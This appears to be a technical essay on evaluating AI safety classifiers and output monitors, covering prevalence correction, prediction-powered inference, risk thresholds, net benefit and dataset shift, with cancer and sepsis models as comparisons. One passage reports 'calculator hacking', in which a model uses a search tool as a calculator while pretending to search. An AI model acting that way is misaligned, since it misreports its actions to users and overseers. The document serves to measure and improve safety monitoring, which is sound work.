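The classifier has to flag harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. With the true sensitivity and specificity, the estimator gives the correct rate of harmful outputs, (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00088 / 0.88 = 0.1%. But the evaluator has only an estimate of specificity, from 800 harmless test outputs.

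| False alarms among 800 harmless outputs | Estimated specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98.5% | 0.66% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 97.5% | −0.47% |

The number of false alarms could easily be four higher or lower by chance, so the test cannot distinguish between these cases. The corrected estimate could be nearly seven times the true prevalence or an impossible negative number.

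Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose this estimator for language-model judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. The variance, with *n* unlabelled outputs and with *m₁* harmful and *m₀* harmless labelled ones, is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − φ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + φ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

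Here *p* is the share flagged. When *φ* is tiny, the sensitivity term almost vanishes and nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity. In the running example, the prevalence is 0.1% and the margin of error is about ±1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between the two classes to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, almost all of them should go to harmless outputs.

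Even then, the method would need about 390,000 labelled harmless outputs to estimate the prevalence to within 0.05 percentage points. Labelling 15,000 random outputs and counting the harmful ones would be just as precise, if the labels were correct.

Several recent papers have run into this problem:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity came from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.
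- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases, which is its estimated false alarm rate. A reader could mistake such a zero for evidence that there are no cases.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check on a food-ordering agent flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the estimator cannot give a prevalence above zero.

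The estimator works better when harm is common, for example when an evaluator measures how often jailbreaks succeed. If 20% of attacks succeed, an error of half a percentage point in specificity shifts the estimate by less than half a point.

### Prediction-powered inference and corrections for judges

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not use sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the evaluator measures by how much the flags overstate harm in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the share flagged in all the traffic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as:

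prevalence = share flagged in all traffic − average of (flag − label) in the labelled sample

Flags and labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain, on average, 10 harmful outputs and about 209 flagged ones, so the flagged share exceeds the harmful share by 1.99 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the flagged share of 2.09% gives a harmful share of 0.1%.

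Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the classifier's contribution by a factor *λ*, chosen to minimise the variance. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives a version close to ordinary PPI. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the running example, with 10,000 error-free human labels and a million outputs in total.

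| Method | Approximate 95% margin around a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | ±0.31 points |
| PPI, random sample | ±0.28 points |
| Counting harmful outputs in a random sample | ±0.062 points |
| PPI++, random sample | ±0.061 points |
| Stratified sample (3,000 flagged, 7,000 not flagged) | ±0.028 points |

PPI beats Rogan–Gladen here, but both are several times worse than ignoring the classifier. Its 20,000 false alarms add more noise than its 900 correct flags remove. PPI++ largely avoids the problem by setting *λ* to about 0.04, which means it hardly uses the classifier. The stratified sample does best because it uses the classifier to decide which outputs people should label. (Its margin is rough, since the unflagged part of the sample often contains no harmful outputs at all.)

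The methods also differ in the labelled data they need. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains unbiased when prevalence differs between the labelled data and the traffic, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI can be biased in that situation, so it needs a random sample of the traffic or one with known weights. On the enriched test set, the classifier flagged 196 outputs and 200 were harmful, so the flags understated the prevalence of harmful outputs by 0.4 percentage points. An evaluator who put that figure into the PPI formula would estimate a prevalence of 2.5% in the traffic, which is 25 times the true value.

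The Rogan–Gladen estimator is attractive for comparing AI models because sensitivity and specificity can be reused, but reusing them is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's *J*, a measure of quality equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

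When harm is rare, a corrected comparison can mislead even if it passes the check Fiedler recommends, that *J* is high and similar for both models. The classifier in the running example has an excellent *J* of 0.88. Suppose its specificity is 98.0% on one model's outputs and 97.9% on another's, and that 0.1% of each model's outputs are harmful. Correcting both results with a specificity of 98.0% would make the second model look twice as harmful as the first. No test of ordinary size could detect such a small difference in specificity.

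### Rates in real traffic

Companies have published a few estimates of how often serious problems occur in ordinary use. The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describe signs of distress or attachment in users' conversations, so they are not rates of harmful outputs.

| What the company estimated | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
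| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For a classifier that reads messages, the relevant prevalence is the lower one in the last column. The rate of harmful replies should be lower still, because the model handles many of these conversations well.

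*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. These problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health, so the overall prevalence would be too low for a service devoted to either topic.

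The outcome was hundreds of times more common in the clinical cohorts described earlier. About 15% of the trauma patients in CRASH-2 died, 43% of the hospital patients with covid-19 deteriorated, and 49% of the women in the ADNEX test had a malignant tumour.

The low rates are uncertain because they depend on automatic detectors. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 20,000, those mistakes would account for half of a measured rate of 0.01%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. It also reports that its updated GPT-5 model gave compliant answers in 92% of more than 1,000 mental health conversations. It chose those conversations because models tended to fail on them, so the remaining 8% is not a rate for ordinary traffic.

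Developers can try to estimate the prevalence before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply and used another model to grade it. Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web search tool as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Since the odds of harm after a flag are proportional to the odds before it, an evaluator who relied on that prediction would have underestimated the odds that a flagged reply was harmful by a factor of about 21.

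Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applied the method to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, and the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. They were much less accurate for failures connected with tools and long tasks, which are uncommon in WildChat. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that occurs in 0.003% of replies, so rarer harms could easily be absent.

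### Cancer screening as a closer comparison

Most of these clinical cohorts consist of people with a known or suspected illness. Cancer screening is a better match for a deployed safety classifier, because it tests people without symptoms, few of whom have the disease. OpenAI makes a similar comparison, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The rarity of harmful outputs therefore weakens the comparison with hospital prediction models more than the comparison with medicine as a whole.

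Screening programmes follow up a positive result with further tests before making a diagnosis. A woman with a suspicious mammogram, for example, has more imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. An operator can likewise send flagged outputs to a second check. If a second classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and made independent errors, it would also flag 810 of the 900 harmful outputs but only about 400 of the 19,980 false alarms. The positive predictive value would rise from 4.3% to 67%, while overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%.

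Making the second check independent of the first is difficult. A biopsy examines tissue that the mammogram could only show indirectly, but two language models reading the same text often make the same mistakes. The second check should draw on something the first lacked, such as a specialist's knowledge or the rest of the user's conversation.

Anthropic reviewed contractors' conversations in two stages after discovering that its bioweapons classifiers had not run on them for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a Claude model screened about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading them could show how many flags were right, but not how many dangerous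 conversations the model had missed.

Cancer screening programmes can learn about their misses in a way that AI operators mostly can't. A cancer that a mammogram fails to detect often causes symptoms before the next screening, and the programme can count these "interval cancers" by linking its records to a cancer registry. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to report it, so the operator has to look for misses among the outputs the classifier did not flag.

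## Setting the threshold and deciding whether the classifier is worth using

In deployment, only 4.3% of the classifier's flags in the running example would be correct. Whether that is too few depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed harmful output. The same comparison determines where the operator should set the threshold.

### From harms to a threshold

Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *B* be the benefit of catching a harmful output, which is the harm of a miss minus any harm that remains after a catch. Let *H* be the harm of a false alarm. The operator should flag the output if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

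p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the threshold *t*, so:

t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B)

The inverse ratio, B/H = (1 − t)/t, is the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one harmful output. This number is one at a threshold of 50%, nine at 10%, and 99 at 1%.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give an example using ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They estimate that death or severe illness follows 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected ones and 5% of unnecessary operations. The benefit of detecting a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of an unnecessary operation is 5. One detected cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, and the risk threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

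The formula works only if the scores are calibrated around the threshold. When Van Calster and colleagues counted a missed malignancy as nine times as bad as a false positive, the formula gave a threshold of 10%. In newer patients, however, the weighted total of errors was lowest at 6%, because ADNEX underestimated their risk.

### Thresholds with a hidden price

Many developers use a threshold of 0.5 by default. For a calibrated score, this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1, but F1 also doesn't account for how harmful each error is. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) cautions that the threshold with the best F1 on prompts may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate, because the main model also refuses some of the prompts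 that the filter misses.

Another common rule is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls the resulting threshold "optimal" for its guards. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In a million deployed outputs from the running example, a point of sensitivity is 10 harmful outputs and a point of specificity is 9,990 harmless ones. Maximising the index would therefore mean accepting up to 999 false alarms to catch one more harmful output. If half the outputs were harmful, it would mean accepting only one. In general, the implied probability threshold equals the prevalence, regardless of how bad either error is.

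The results from Wynants and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters for ADNEX. In their data, 41% of the tumours were malignant.

| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harms | 6% | 98% | 61% |
| Fewest misclassified patients | 31% | 88% | 85% |
| Prevalence | 41% | 83% | 88% |

They add that a threshold fitted to one dataset may not be the best in another, especially if the samples are small.

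### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses the ratio H/B, written as t / (1 − t), to subtract false alarms from catches:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

*N* is the total number of cases. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to a wine importer's profit. The importer has to convert costs in euros to dollars before subtracting them from sales. Similarly, the threshold sets the exchange rate between false alarms and catches.

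At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones as high risk, out of 894. Its net benefit was:

414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.44

This is as good as finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no unnecessary surgery. Whether the model is worth using depends on the alternatives. Treating no one as high risk has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone as high risk finds all 434 cancers but adds 460 false positives:

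434/894 − (460/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.43

The gap between 0.44 and 0.43, though it looks small, is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women. Compared with treating everyone as high risk, ADNEX missed 20 cancers but spared 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses offset 180 of the 296 avoided operations, leaving a gain equivalent to 116.

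A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Clinicians from several countries agreed on a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, and the model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives throughout that range. In a hypothetical prostate cancer example, Vickers and colleagues show that using a model is better than biopsying every man unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. A patient worried enough about cancer to have a threshold that low should have the biopsy whatever the model predicts.

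Overfitting can inflate these curves too. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (*Extensions to decision curve analysis*, 2008) found in simulations that repeated 10-fold cross-validation corrected for it best.

### The running example in deployment

The alternatives to using a safety classifier are to flag every output or to flag none. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a classifier beats flagging nothing if its positive predictive value is above the threshold *t*, and beats flagging everything if the share of harmful outputs among the unflagged ones is below *t*.

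In a million deployed outputs, the running example's classifier catches 900 harmful outputs and raises 19,980 false alarms. It beats flagging nothing only if one catch is worth more than 19,980 / 900, or about 22, false alarms. Of the 979,120 unflagged outputs, 100 are harmful, so flagging everything would catch 100 more and raise 979,020 more false alarms, or about 9,790 for each additional catch. The classifier is therefore better than both flagging nothing and flagging everything if a catch is worth between about 22 and 9,790 false alarms.

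The table shows net benefit per million outputs for four values in and around that range. Flagging nothing always scores 0.

| False alarms accepted per catch | Threshold | Classifier | Flag everything | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | −1,320 | −110,000 | Flag nothing |
| 99 | 1% | 698 | −9,091 | Classifier |
| 999 | 0.1% | 880 | 0 | Classifier |
| 19,999 | 0.005% | 899 | 950 | Flag everything |

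On the enriched test set, the classifier would have a net benefit of 0.18 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.11 for flagging everything. An evaluator who forgot to correct for prevalence would therefore recommend a classifier that does more harm than good. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives the same warning about choosing thresholds by cost.

A classifier with a negative net benefit may be flagging too much, and could still be useful at a stricter threshold. Suppose that at a stricter threshold it caught 600 harmful outputs and raised 2,000 false alarms. If one catch is worth nine false alarms, the net benefit would be 600 − 2,000/9, or about 378. Hoessly cites a proof that a moderately calibrated model does no worse on average than flagging everything or flagging nothing, provided the threshold matches the relative harms of misses and false alarms.

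The break-even figure of 22 is also uncertain, because it depends on 16 false alarms among 800 harmless test outputs. Across the confidence interval for that rate, the break-even would range from 13 to 36. Measuring the share of real traffic that the classifier flags would be an easy way to narrow this range.

### What happens to a flagged output

The harm of a false alarm depends on what the operator does with the flag. Blocking deprives a user of a legitimate answer. Human review takes a few minutes of someone's time, and a second classifier uses a little computing power. With hypothetical prices, the same flags can be worth acting on in one case and not in another:

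| Action | False alarms accepted per catch | Threshold | Is a positive predictive value of 4.3% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the output | 10 | 9% | No |
| Send it to a person | 49 | 2% | Yes |
| Send it to a second classifier | 1,999 | 0.05% | Yes |

The second classifier can also make blocking worthwhile. If its errors were independent of the first classifier's, blocking only what both flag would leave 810 catches and about 400 false alarms. If one catch is worth ten false alarms, the net benefit would be equivalent to 770 catches, minus about 10 for running the second classifier on 20,880 outputs.

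*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model that predicts which queries to a clinical AI system will lead to a rejected answer. If a flag withholds the answer, the threshold is strict, and 88% of flags are correct. If a flag only displays a warning, a looser threshold catches 94% to 99% of the rejections. The thresholds come from weighted versions of the F1 score, which Van Calster and colleagues criticise as much as F1 itself, but it makes sense to set the threshold according to what a flag does.

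Operators can also combine blocking and review. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes a filter for documents planted to mislead an AI model. The filter passes each document, blocks it or escalates it to a human reviewer, with separate penalties for a miss, a false block and a review. Suppose these penalties are 20, 1 and 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. If a document has probability *p* of being malicious, the average penalty is 20*p* for passing it, 1 − *p* for blocking it and 0.5 for reviewing it. The penalty is lowest if the filter passes the document when *p* is below 2.5%, sends it to review when *p* is between 2.5% and 50%, and blocks it when *p* is above 50%. If the penalty for a review were more than about 0.95, review would never be the best choice.

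Some of these costs are easy to measure. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of review for a content moderation system from reviewers' time and hourly pay. They estimated the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose, and set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. Measuring errors by lost customers may suit a business protecting its revenue, but it leaves out harm to anyone who is not a customer.

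A positive net benefit for one action does not justify using a classifier for another. The model in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicts deaths in neurocritical care and had a positive net benefit at the thresholds tested, but nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived. The paper warns that its analysis does not include the specific harms of false predictions of death, and that doctors should not use the threshold to limit treatment.

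### When reviewers can read only a fixed number of flags

Net benefit assumes the operator can act on every flag. If reviewers can read only 2,000 of the 20,880 flagged outputs and choose them at random, they will find about 86 of the 900 harmful ones, and overall sensitivity will fall from 90% to 9%. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that remains under such limits the realized net benefit. One of their examples is a model for intensive care admissions in a hospital with three free beds.

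Reviewers should read the highest-scoring outputs first, so the ranking at the top of the list matters more than sensitivity at the original threshold. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports results for patients ranked by their predicted risk of an asthma attack. The top 20% of patients included 44.5% of all those who had an attack, and 14% of the patients in the top 20% had one. The top 1% included only 4.6% of all those who had an attack, but 29.5% of the patients in the top 1% had one.

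The threshold based on harms still applies when the number of reviews is limited. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that measures based on a fixed quota assume more cases are worth acting on than the quota allows. If reviewers can read 2,000 outputs but only 1,200 have a high enough probability of harm to justify a review, reading another 800 would waste effort.

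### Choosing between models

Hu uses a similar calculation to compare the moderation models in Safety-Flag:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the prevalence, FA the false alarm rate, Miss the miss rate, and λ the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. The model with the lowest *R* is the best choice. In most of the conditions Hu considers, that is Qwen2.5 32B. At low prevalence OLMo 2 7B does best, while Gemma 2 9B wins only if prevalence is high and a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

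Hu does not include flagging everything or flagging nothing in this comparison. The table adds them, using Hu's error rates and formula.

| Prevalence and cost of a miss | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Gemma 2 9B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, λ = 1 | 0.32 | **0.14** | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5%, λ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | **0.05** | 0.95 |
| 5%, λ = 10 | 0.36 | **0.22** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
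| 50%, λ = 10 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 5.00 | **0.50** |

In the second row, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the three models, but using no model would result in less than half that loss. With these error rates, OLMo is never the best option, because Qwen2.5 32B does better whenever misses are weighted heavily enough for OLMo to beat flagging nothing.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, using Qwen2.5 32B is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is at least 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio needed on ordinary traffic is probably lower, because many of the benchmark's harmless items resemble harmful ones and so cause more false alarms.

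### When prevalence and costs are uncertain

An operator rarely knows the prevalence exactly. In the running example, the break-even point is about 222 false alarms per catch at a prevalence of 0.01%, 22 at 0.1% and 2 at 1%. An operator willing to accept 300 false alarms per catch can use the classifier without knowing which of these prevalences is right, but one willing to accept only 50 needs a better estimate.

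*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging net benefit over a range of plausible prevalences. The average is weighted evenly on a log-odds scale, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. The method holds fixed how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm, because letting that vary as well produces formulas that are hard to interpret. The average can hide a loss at one end of the range, so an evaluator should report the net benefit at both ends as well.

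If we know the prevalence but are uncertain how much worse one kind of error is than the other, we can use a method from Flores, Schiff and colleagues that averages a model's losses over a range of thresholds. It is a version of the Brier score that moves any prediction outside the range to the nearest end, because every threshold in the range would lead to the same decision about that case. They applied it to models for breast cancer risk, where experts recommend preventive treatment at thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Of the four models they compared, one had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score when only thresholds in that range were counted.

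### Harms without an agreed price

All these methods require a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Critics can object that there is no agreed way to weigh a blocked chemistry question against help with a weapon that could kill thousands. They might add that one such miss could outweigh any number of false alarms.

Taken literally, the second claim rules out running the service. If a miss does infinite harm, the threshold is zero and the operator has to block every output. No number of tests could provide enough evidence of safety either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives how many tests without a failure a regulator should require before a model's release. If the regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, it should require at least 915 tests for a failure rate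 of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. The required number grows without limit as an unsafe release is judged worse relative to a delay.

Vickers and colleagues give a similar answer to people who say they do not know the right threshold. Anyone who uses a model to make decisions needs a threshold, and any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. But having to choose a threshold does not make that judgment right, or give the operator the authority to make it for people who might be hurt.

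If people can't settle on an exact number of false positives to accept for each case found, they can agree on a range. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the lowest and highest numbers that a reasonable person would accept. In the running example, someone who would accept 50 false positives per case found and someone who would accept 5,000 should both prefer the classifier to flagging everything or nothing, though they would disagree about where to set its threshold.

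A fixed limit on one type of error is simpler. A regulator could require a classifier to catch at least 99% of a certain kind of harm, or an operator could limit false alarms to 0.1%. Van Calster and colleagues' objection to fixed limits on false alarms also applies to a minimum sensitivity. Suppose that raising the running example's sensitivity from 90% to 99% increased its false alarm rate from 2% to 20%. Per million outputs, the classifier would catch 90 more harmful ones but raise about 180,000 more false alarms, or 2,000 for each extra harmful output caught. An operator can adopt a fixed limit after calculating this ratio and judging it acceptable.

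Caps also depend on the test data. In addition to its "optimal" threshold, *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets a "pessimistic" one at the lowest score of any known harmful case, so that the classifier misses none of them. With 200 such cases, the miss rate on new ones could still be 1.5%, and a single mislabelled case could push the threshold close to zero. Results under a cap on false alarms also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with the models' own refusals at equal false alarm rates. Llama Guard 3's median advantage over refusals was 0.068 with the cap set on all 536 harmless prompts, but 0.031 with it set on one part of them.

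Operators can also set a separate threshold for each type of harm. Suppose a classifier scores outputs separately for weapons and insults, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% for each. If a million outputs include 10 that help with weapons and 500 that are insulting, it raises about 111 false alarms per catch for weapons and about 2 for insults. An operator who would accept 10,000 false alarms per catch for weapons but only one for insults should lower the weapons threshold and raise the insults threshold. Anthropic's wide safety margin around dangerous requests reflects a similar judgement.

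A separate threshold for each type of harm needs its own test data, and the most severe harms usually have the fewest examples. Using cases from another type of harm is risky. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* found that results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, could make a filter look less sensitive to the choice of threshold than it was on the harder prompts from XSTest.

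## Testing the classifier on outputs unlike its training data

In deployment, outputs may come from a newer AI model than the one that produced the training data, users may raise different topics, or the operator may rewrite its harm policy. Dataset shift is the general term for such differences between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it is used on in deployment. A shift can greatly worsen one performance measure without affecting another, so the evaluator first has to work out what has changed.

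### Prevalence, case mix and the meaning of harm

The simplest shift is in prevalence alone. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC hold, and Bayes' rule can correct the positive predictive value and the calibration.

A shift in case mix changes the kinds of harmful or harmless outputs the classifier receives. Suppose half of the 200 harmful test outputs in the running example are blatant and half are subtle, and the classifier catches 98 of the 100 blatant ones and 82 of the 100 subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 90%. In a deployment where nine in ten harmful outputs are subtle, sensitivity would be 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 82%, or about 84%, even though the classifier handles each kind as well as before. Correcting for prevalence doesn't account for this change, so the evaluator needs separate results for each kind and an estimate of how common each is in deployment.

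The meaning of the label can also change. Suppose the operator revises its policy to forbid extreme dieting advice, and 40 of the 800 harmless test outputs now count as harmful. The classifier learned the old policy and flags only 2 of the 40. It now catches 182 of 240 harmful outputs, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 76% even though the outputs and their scores are the same.

| What changes | Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC | Calibration |
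|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | Stay the same | Changes |
| Case mix | Usually change | Can hold, if the classifier's inputs capture the difference |
| Meaning of "harmful" | Usually change | Usually changes |

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the label by comparing one set of model scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three official definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the clinical research definition and 0.85 under the public health surveillance definition. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% across the definitions. The model had been trained on the research definition, so the results show that changing the label can raise a model's AUROC as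 well as lower it.

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that whether a model stays calibrated when the case mix changes depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. Age and cholesterol, for example, help cause later heart attacks. A specialist clinic sees more high-risk patients than a general practice, but if two patients with the same risk factors have the same risk in both places, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated. Its AUROC changes because the patients are more alike or more varied. In diagnosis, the outcome causes the predictors, as when a heart attack causes chest pain. If heart attacks look the same everywhere and only their frequency differs, the AUROC stays the same but the model is no longer calibrated.

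To test this, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The data also contained no calibration measures, so the reanalysis could not test the half of the theory that concerns calibration.

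Safety classifiers do not fit neatly into either group. A user's harmful aim shapes the text, much as a disease produces symptoms. But raters assign the label by reading the text, so under a fixed policy the same text should get the same label in any deployment. A classifier that used everything in the text could in principle stay calibrated. Real classifiers reduce the text to 12 features or to whatever patterns they have learned, so outputs with the same score may be harmful more often in one setting than in another. Evaluators should therefore measure both discrimination and calibration, and expect both to change across settings.

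### External validation and leaving out one group at a time

In an external validation, researchers apply a finished model, unchanged, to data from another time, place or setting. Riley and colleagues distinguish tests of reproducibility, which use a population similar to the original one, from tests of transportability, which deliberately use a different one. They advise researchers to expect some miscalibration, and to expect more when the new data differ more from the original data.

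Debray and colleagues list several versions, which have rough equivalents for safety classifiers:

| New data for a clinical model | New data for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospital | Later outputs from the same service |
| Patients at another hospital | Outputs from another AI model |
| Patients in hospital instead of general practice | Outputs from a medical chatbot instead of a general one |
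| Children instead of adults | Outputs in another language |

A random split does not belong in the table, because its two parts differ only by chance. Debray and colleagues also dislike the word "validation" because it suggests that a model passes or fails, when the study only measures how well the model performs on one more set of data.

A good result is also weak evidence if the new data closely resemble the training data. Van Amsterdam points out that if discrimination and calibration both stay the same, the two settings probably did not differ in any way that matters. It is more reassuring when one changes as expected and the other stays the same.

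Developers who have data from several sources can test transportability before they finish the classifier. The method is called internal–external cross-validation. Medical researchers usually leave out one hospital at a time. For a safety classifier, the steps would be:

1. Group the training outputs by something that will differ in deployment, such as the AI model that wrote them.
2. Set one group aside and repeat every training step on the others, including the choice of features and threshold.
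3. Test the result on the group set aside.
4. Repeat for each group, and report every result along with the average.
5. Train the final classifier on all the groups.

The choice of groups depends on what the developer expects to change. Leaving out one AI model simulates the release of a new model, and leaving out one type of attack simulates a new jailbreak. Leaving out a harm category is a harsher test. A classifier trained without any examples of fraud labelled as harmful has no basis for flagging it, so a poor result may mean only that the training data didn't cover that part of the policy. A general language model with the whole policy in its prompt might do much better.

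Small groups make the results hard to interpret. If the 60 harmful training outputs in the running example came equally from four AI models, each test would include 15. Catching 13 of 15 gives a sensitivity of 87% with a confidence interval from 62% to 96%, so the four results could differ widely by chance.

An evaluator cannot retrain a guard bought from another company but can still report its results for each group. For a prompted judge, the evaluator can leave a group out when choosing the prompt and threshold.

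### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known recent case of a medical model failing external validation is a sepsis model from Epic, whose records software serves about half of US patients. The model gives each hospital patient a regularly updated risk score, and hospitals set the score that triggers an alert to staff. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test in 2021.

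The researchers used records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an early warning would matter most.

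Much of the gap seems to come from the label. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after an intervention. A separate study of 11,512 hospital stays defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 86%. The hospitals differed too, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

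Epic objected that the Michigan threshold was low and would therefore produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A low threshold could explain some of the alerts but not the missed cases, because lowering a threshold can only raise sensitivity. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUROC.

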